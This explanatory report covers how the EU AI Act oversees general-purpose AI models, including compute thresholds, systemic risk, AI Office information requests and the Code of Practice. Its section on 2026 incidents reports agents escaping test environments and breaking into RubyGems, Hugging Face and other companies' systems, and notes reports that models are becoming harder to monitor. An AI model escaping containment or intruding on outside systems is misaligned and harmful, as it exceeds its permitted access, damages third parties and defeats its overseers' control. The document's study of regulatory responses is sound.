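# Public oversight of general-purpose AI: market supervision and systemic risk assessment

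## Two ways to oversee a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and describing images, and that companies can build many different products on. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Public authorities oversee such models in two ways. In a compliance check, officials determine whether a company has met its legal duties. In a systemic risk assessment, they consider what large-scale harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is and whether it is acceptable. They may do this even if the company has broken no rule.

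The European Union does both under one law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. For general-purpose models, the Act also gives both tasks to one body, the AI Office within the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, roughly as one might distinguish an engine from a car. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model does the inferring. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, describes models as essential components that become systems only once someone adds further parts,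 such as a user interface. A chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants are both systems, and the same model may be part of both.

Different companies often handle the different stages, and the Act names each role. The firm that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name is the model's provider. Another firm that builds a recruitment tool on that model is a downstream provider, and an employer that uses the tool to sift applications is a deployer. "Placing on the market" means first making a model or system available in the EU, paid or free, and most duties start then. One company can hold several roles. If a provider puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot to the public, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the company has duties for both.

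The line between a model and a system is not always clear. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds more broadly that definitions of a model are sparse and that many derive from the definition of a system. This causes practical problems when a law gives model providers and system providers separate duties. A modern chatbot, for example, comes with filters, search and stored memories of past conversations, and it is not obvious which of these are part of the model.

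### How product law works

The AI Act is essentially a product law, following the pattern the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set requirements for a kind of product. The company that sells it must ensure that it meets them, in some cases with an outside body checking its work. Public authorities then inspect products on the market and have faulty ones corrected or withdrawn. This work is called market surveillance, a term that *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) takes from the general EU law, Regulation 2019/1020.

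The AI Act extends that general law to AI systems by requiring authorities to read every reference to a product in the older regulation as including AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's full text of the amended Act, sets out the resulting procedure. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system meets all the Act's requirements. If it does not, the authority orders the company to make it comply, withdraw it (stop it from reaching further customers) or recall it (take it back, or disable it where people already use it). The company has at most 15 working days to act. If it does too little in that time, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states,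 which then have three months to object.

If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people, the authority must also require the company to remove the danger. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. Product law therefore addresses danger as well as compliance, but it is limited because the authority looks at one system at a time.

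General-purpose models fit this pattern badly because product law relies heavily on intended purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), authorities judge a product as used for its intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. An inspector can check a recruitment tool against the purpose its provider states in the instructions, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check it against, and its provider cannot know most of the products that other firms will build on it.

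The Act therefore gives models a chapter of their own, while keeping the vocabulary of placing on the market, withdrawal and recall. Providers of general-purpose models must, as a rule:

- keep technical documentation;
- inform downstream providers about what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The most capable models form an upper tier, called models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also test the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

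### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one dense sentence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

The sentence first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The word "specific" narrows the requirement further. Almost any model can write a spam email, so it is hard to call spam a risk specific to the most advanced ones. Finding unknown flaws in hospital software is a better candidate, as long as only the most advanced models can do it.

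Next, the risk must be one "having a significant impact on the Union market". A trivial danger would not qualify, nor would one confined to other continents. The impact may be "due to their reach", meaning how widely the models spread through the economy. This phrase does not mention harm, but harm still matters because the Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Alternatively, the impact may come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, officials can treat something as a systemic risk before anyone has been hurt.

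The last condition is that the harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider through downstream providers to deployers and the people their systems affect. A harm meets this condition if it can spread this way, even if it has not yet done so.

In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists many risks that might fit this description, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and damage to democratic processes. It also lists a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or field of activity. According to the recital, risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on its reliability, autonomy and access to tools, and on how easily users can remove its safeguards. The European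 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives fewer examples: loss of control, cyber offence, threats to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

### The same model, examined twice

To check, for example, whether a provider has published the required summary of its training content, officials at the AI Office look for the summary and compare it with the official template. They may find that it is adequate, missing or not detailed enough. If the provider has fallen short, the Commission can require it to comply and can fine it. This kind of oversight is retrospective because officials can find a breach only after it has happened.

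Now suppose the same officials want to know whether the model could help an amateur shut down a hospital network. No document settles this, so they need tests of the model, reports of incidents, details of the provider's safeguards and the judgement of specialists, who may well disagree. They can only estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and somebody then has to decide whether the risk is tolerable. They have to do this before an attack happens, since the purpose is to prevent one. The inquiry may end with no action, or with the Commission requiring new safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Under the Act, the Commission can require new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but it does not have to find that the provider broke the law.

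In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two separate purposes. The Office can assess a provider's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks.

Yet the two tasks overlap, because assessing systemic risk is one of the duties on providers in the upper tier. A regulator can confirm that a provider has complied by carrying out an assessment without establishing that its conclusion is correct, since a provider could submit a long, well-organized file and still be mistaken about its model.

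### A thousand deployers and one model

A calculation with invented figures shows why the second kind of inquiry is useful even though the first already exists. Suppose 1,000 deployers, including hospitals, banks and town halls, each use an AI system for something important, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious fault in the coming year. How the faults combine matters more than the exact figures.

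If every deployer uses a different model and the faults are independent, the expected number of faults in a year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and in roughly 96% of years between 4 and 16 deployers have a fault. The chance that all 1,000 have a fault in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

If all 1,000 deployers use one model, and that model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all, the expected number of failures a year is still 10 (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0). But on average, nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 deployers fail together in the remaining one. The standard deviation is now about 99.5, roughly 32 times larger than if the failures were independent.

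An inspector who visits the deployers one by one will write down "1%" a thousand times in either case. Adding up the reports gives 10 in either case. What differs is whether the faults coincide, and that is not a fact about any single deployer. Only someone who knows which model each deployer relies on can see it. The Act's general definition of risk is no help if officials apply it deployer by deployer, because the severity of one failure depends on how many others happen at the same time. When ten hospitals lose a triage tool, staff can send patients to the hospital down the road. When every hospital loses it, they cannot. (Central banks watch the banking system as a whole, as well as single banks, for much the same reason.)

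Market surveillance partly solves this problem. An authority that finds a fault extending beyond its own country must tell the other countries' authorities, and the company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. But these duties only help once somebody has found the fault, and they apply to the system rather than the model. If the 1,000 deployers had bought 40 different products built on the same model, authorities might open 40 separate cases before anyone traced the fault to the model.

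Sharing a model does help the supervisor, because one thorough test of that model could replace 1,000 inspections. If the deployers instead use five independent models, with 200 deployers on each, the expected number of faults is again 10, and the chance that all 1,000 fail falls to one in ten billion. But the chance that at least 200 fail together rises from 1% to about 4.9%. These probabilities assume that the five models fail independently, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on much the same data.

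The shared fault in this example has the reach that Article 3(65) describes, and it spreads along the value chain. But a mundane fault, such as mishandling dates, would be hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities, so the legal definition is narrower than the arithmetic suggests.

### The bodies and the dates

Five sets of institutions share the work:

- The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models and, since the Digital Omnibus widened its remit, some of the systems built on them.
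- The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission and national governments on applying the Act consistently.
- The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and it can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a possible systemic risk.
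- The Advisory Forum brings together industry, civil society and academia to give technical advice to the Board and the Commission.
- National authorities carry out market surveillance of the AI systems that do not fall to the AI Office, and every member state must have at least one authority for this task.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that between those dates the AI Office could engage with providers informally but could not compel them to do anything. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

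The rules for products take effect later. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules on a model for at least 16 months before a hiring tool built on it has to meet the high-risk requirements.

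## Which models are covered, and from what moment

A company's obligations under these rules depend on how the law classifies its model and whether the law applies to that model yet. Classification is mostly arithmetic, though borderline cases are open to argument. When the law starts to apply is disputed, because in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computers during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing at all.

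### Counting operations

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold, requiring among other things that it display "significant generality". Generality cannot be measured directly, so the Commission added a threshold for training compute in its 2025 guidelines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) quotes the test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its provider used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the total measures how much computing the training used.

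The test is only indicative. A model that plays chess or forecasts the weather is not covered, however much computing power its developer used. A model that generates language can also fall outside the rules if it does little besides produce song lyrics. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act itself sets the threshold for the upper tier. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold.

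Providers can estimate where they stand before they train anything. For the transformer networks behind today's language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

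A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, uses an estimated 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. That is just under the 10²³ threshold, so the Commission would not normally treat the model as general-purpose, even if it writes fluent text on any subject. The same model would reach the threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

For a large model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the 10²⁵ threshold for the upper tier. The model crosses that threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, with 72% of the training run remaining.

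The formula can give an estimate that is too low or too high. It counts only the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute, including later work such as fine-tuning, so a model estimated to be slightly under the threshold may be over it. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and counting more than that fraction makes the estimate too high. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion for each token, its estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply.

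### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The developer of the large model above would know from its training plan that the model will meet the condition, so it may have to notify the Commission months before the model is ready to sell.

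The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. The Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an online guide to the Act, explains that the Commission may set the presumption aside if the model is not among the most advanced. This option matters more each year because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the technology while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed, so a model that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027 and still exceed the threshold.

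A model can be dangerous even if it took little compute to train. The Commission can therefore designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, input and output types, benchmark results and number of users.

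The Commission may also change the 10²⁵ figure as technology develops. Its online guide still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold in spring 2026, and Qureshi and colleagues used both figures that year.

### A protein model outside the definition

The Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose, which leaves a gap. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 falls into this gap.

The company EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 to work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein, such as a stretch of its sequence, some of its three-dimensional shape or keywords for what it should do, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can then try out thousands of candidates on a computer much faster than they could in a laboratory. This helps them design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help somebody design a pathogen.

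To judge how serious that is, Qureshi and colleagues took a standard chain of seven steps, from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent, and identified four that ESM3 might make easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did not measure any effect. They acknowledge that obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The claim that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore plausible but unproven. The upper tier's duties exist to reduce this sort of uncertainty, since they would oblige the provider to investigate the risk.

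Several passages of the Act support including ESM3. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider.

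But the Commission's guidelines require language because, according to paragraph 19, a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other medium brings such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 produces proteins instead. The guidelines also exclude models of "physical systems", which nearly describes ESM3. If the model is not general-purpose, it cannot enter the upper tier, and its provider has no duty under the Act to assess whether it could help someone make a weapon. Qureshi and colleagues see the same problem with other biological models, including AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

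One could defend the Commission's reading on the grounds that legislators may have had language models in mind when they mentioned biological sequences, and saw a chatbot's ability to handle DNA as a warning sign. The result is still odd, because a model that handles both biological sequences and English is easier to regulate than one that handles only the sequences, regardless of which is better at designing proteins.

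Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest ESM3 a training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. That number looks wrong, which matters for the remedy. With their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹), or about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is one-fifteenth of the threshold. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach that compute with a little more than two passes through the data.

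The paper proposes, among other things, that the Commission delete the language requirement, which it could do alone because the guidelines are its own. If the corrected arithmetic is right, this would cover the largest ESM3 model, which EvolutionaryScale offers only through an online service with safety filters. It would probably not cover the smallest model, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most.

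The paper's other proposals do not depend on the compute figure. The Commission could accept that a model is general enough if it performs a wide range of tasks within one science, and designate ESM3 under Article 51. The paper treats this as the easiest short-term fix and would combine it with new guidelines. Legislators could instead amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. That would close the gap properly but could take years. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, but those controls would not stop a would-be attacker already inside the EU.

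### When the duties begin

Most duties under product law start when a product is placed on the market. That starting point works for some of the duties on models, such as informing downstream companies, because the information is of no use to them until they can obtain the model.

For systemic risk, the Commission takes a different view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its statement that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This run is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from most of its data. It can begin many months before release.

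The practical argument for starting oversight early is that a capable model can cause harm before anyone buys it. This used to be hypothetical. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that the Act tacitly assumes a model or system can be "meaningfully bounded at deployment", and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They think this assumption is workable for conventional AI but brittle for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. An agent with tools and a network connection can affect outsiders during a test, before it is deployed.

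### The incidents of 2026

The first of the cases that led to this dispute occurred in May 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models reached RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May, reopened four days later and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that the agents had used the site only to get onto the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

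In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web called this the first documented case of an agent escaping its test and attacking another company's live systems. The public had not yet heard about RubyGems.

Days later, on 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. According to Google, the model had treated them as part of the exercise.

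Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the Hugging Face and Claude incidents before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The officials expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would follow up formally.

In the RubyGems case, by contrast, independent security researchers made the incident public on 11 September, four months after it happened. A week later a Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report about it, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (in English, "OpenAI did not report a security incident") adds that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack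 to the AI Office. The company had not reported another case, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised discussion board.

The missing report was not as clearly a breach as the headlines suggested. Providers in the upper tier must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Four days without new accounts at a software registry might not qualify. Euractiv notes that the law does not specify how serious an incident must be, and infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

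The definition causes a further difficulty because legislators wrote it for AI systems, not models. An agent can usually count as a system, since the European Commission's help desk for the Act explains that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface. But the provider of the model has the duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report after a breakout. The RubyGems incident supports this finding, because the public learned of it from outside researchers.

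### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. In its online guide, the Commission also describes research, development and prototyping before release as "not subject to this regulation". That description is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Soares that duties begin with pre-training.

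Lawyers who doubt the Act's reach argue that this exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers, and both the Hugging Face and Claude incidents took place during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's structure helps their case. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that opinion is divided on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release. The definition of a provider also supports them, because it includes placing the model on the market. On a strict reading, a company with an unreleased model is not yet that model's provider, so nobody has the provider's duties.

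The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for a planned trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI planned a contained test and lost control of it, so this exception does not seem to apply, even though the test reached Hugging Face. A court could stretch the exception to cover accidents, but the wording gives little support for that.

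Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument that the duty begins before release. It requires providers in the upper tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use. The reference to development would add very little if the duty began only at release. The notification rule supports the same reading, since a provider may have to notify the Commission while training is still under way.

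The two positions can be reconciled. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the company was free to run the test, but its risk management would be at fault because it had not properly considered what the model might do if the test environment failed.

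How far this theory applies depends on the model's status in each incident. If the model was already on the EU market, the exemption should not apply, because it covers only activity before release. If the company released the model later, the AI Office could then ask whether its risk assessment had dealt properly with the development stage, including any escape. The Commission is weakest where a company never releases the model. It then has to rely on its lifecycle reading alone, and powers to withdraw or recall a model are no use when customers do not have it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that providers can also say they have shut a model down and are using a different one.

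Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers but lacks the backing to use them. In his reply to Soares, he said the Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He wants the Commission to give the Office political support, resources and technical expertise so that it can act at once.

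His answer does not fully address the lawyers' objection, because the last item on his list assumes that the model has been released. He also called for clearer rules against irresponsible conduct by companies, backed by dissuasive fines, but rejected a ban on research. His call for clearer rules is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

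Pandit suggested a more modest approach using the Code of Practice, the voluntary EU code of July 2025 on how providers can meet their duties. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could check whether they kept those promises. He also wants regulators to spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. This would leave the legal question open, but it might prevent the next escape sooner than a court case would.

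Gori compared the escape of an AI agent to a situation covered by the EU's law on liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. An AI company could make the same argument about an escaped agent. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The second approach seems better suited to systemic risk, because hardly any company intends its model to escape, so a defence based on intention would excuse nearly all of them.

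### No formal proceedings so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents. Some press reports in October, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described an investigation, which was fair in the everyday sense of the word. The AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

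A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The May and July incidents are a complication because they happened in the year when providers' duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. If the Commission opens a case and a company contests it, the EU's courts may have to decide whether a company is still only doing research when its model is inside someone else's network.

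## How the AI Office checks providers' documents

In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in writing, which is how most formal supervision of general-purpose models starts. Every provider has to prepare certain documents, whether or not its model is in the upper tier. The Office can demand to see them and ask further questions.

### Four duties for every provider

Article 53 of the Act first requires the provider to document the model's architecture and number of parameters, how it trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but does not have to publish it.

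The model's provider must also give downstream providers a second set of information, with enough detail about what the model can and cannot do for them to meet their own duties. The model's provider may withhold trade secrets. A firm building a recruitment tool, for example, needs to know where the underlying model tends to go wrong in order to document its own product. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set, unless the model is in the upper tier.

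The third duty is to have a copyright policy. EU law generally lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not reserved that use. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects such reservations, such as a website file containing instructions for automated crawlers to stay out.

Finally, the provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the Commission. According to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the summary lists the main data collections used to train the model. A large provider also names the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A newspaper can use this list to check whether a provider relied heavily on its website, though the summary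 is not detailed enough for a novelist to look up a particular book.

### What a request for information must contain

The Commission can demand any of these documents, the risk documentation that upper-tier providers keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the current text of the provision, lists what each request must include:

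- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information the Commission wants;
- a period for replying;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Act has no standard deadline, so the Commission sets one for each request. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes they make.

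The power to request information is tied to compliance, so officials cannot use it to ask a company about a danger that no duty covers. However, the Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to request information that the Panel needs for its own work. In practice, the limit matters little for models in the upper tier, because almost any sensible question about large-scale harm also concerns whether the provider has assessed and mitigated systemic risk.

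The consequences of not replying are less clear. In EU competition law, the Commission can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or adopt a formal decision, which the company must answer or face a fine. Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, which the provider must answer. Yet the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for model providers.

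Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") says the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both. Christoph mentions no second request and expects fines for providers that fail to respond. The Act's article on fines supports this stricter reading, because it covers any failure to comply with a request under Article 91. The second request is therefore probably the Commission's chosen practice, and a company would be taking a risk by relying on it.

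### The first requests, August 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on informal exchanges that it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback for when dialogue is not enough.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, three weeks after its powers took effect. The Commission confirmed them in stages, so press reports give different dates. On 26 August Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman as saying they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI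 powers* (The Star, 2026) is based on the Commission's statement of 1 September.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. One set, about safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to all of them because it had already been in close dialogue with some. It asked how the companies protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. After the summer's incidents, another obvious question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included this.

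For the other questions, on copyright and training data, the Commission picked developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The first group was easy to identify because anyone can see whether a summary is online.

The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot determine how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, while Borak gives the same figure for the questions on safety, security and training combined. According to Mätzler, providers in the upper tier received additional questions about their extra duties, which suggests that the two groups overlapped.

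No result of the August round has become public either. The Star describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and the only visible follow-up concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It had probably not received a full report of every incident, since it asked how many there were.

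### Complaints and whistleblowers

Providers choose what to write in their documents. To get information from other people as well, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler.

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain. The complaint must set out the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why the downstream provider thinks the model's provider broke them. Downstream providers are well placed to notice problems because they can compare the information they received with how the model behaves in their own product. But a small firm that has built its business on one company's model may not want to report that company.

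Members of the public usually know less about a model, but some know a lot about one aspect of it. For example, a publisher can check its server records to see whether a crawler ignored its instructions.

Whistleblowers may be the most valuable source, because only insiders can compare what a company told the Commission with what it discussed internally. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of its rules, which protects them against retaliation at work. This protection may do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

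### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers in the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, the Act lets providers rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission in some other way that it fulfils them adequately.

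A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its simplest way of showing that it complies with the law. Signing the Code also does not prove that a company follows it.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, and in 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph describes them, signatories enjoy "increased trust", while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

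Before enforcement began, Christoph suggested asking every signatory to demonstrate how it was keeping its commitments, so that gaps would be found before they became accepted practice. The Commission took a narrower approach in August and wrote to companies with visible gaps and to some of the leading developers. It did not write to companies with which it was already in dialogue, which fits the idea of rewarding cooperation. But because the recipients have not been named, outsiders cannot tell whether signatories fared better than non-signatories. Signing does not protect a company in any case, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in October.

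### A model of proxy compliance

A provider that writes its own documents could satisfy every request and still do little to make its model safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when that would be the rational choice.

In their model, a provider makes two decisions. It chooses its auditability, t, which is how far it opens itself to scrutiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and its mitigation, e, which is the work that makes harm less likely. The probability of harm is

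q = θ − e

where θ is the risk without any mitigation, and q cannot fall below zero. The customer, a deployer, then decides how closely to monitor the model, m. The probability that evidence emerges on which a regulator can act is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring reveal. The provider's expected penalty is proportional to q × (p + Δ). The last term, Δ, represents the regulator's independent means of finding out, such as audits that the provider does not control.

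The provider must reach a minimum level of auditability to sell its model. Further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the provider stops at the minimum. It then mitigates risks only as much as the threat of a penalty makes worthwhile, which is not much if evidence rarely emerges.

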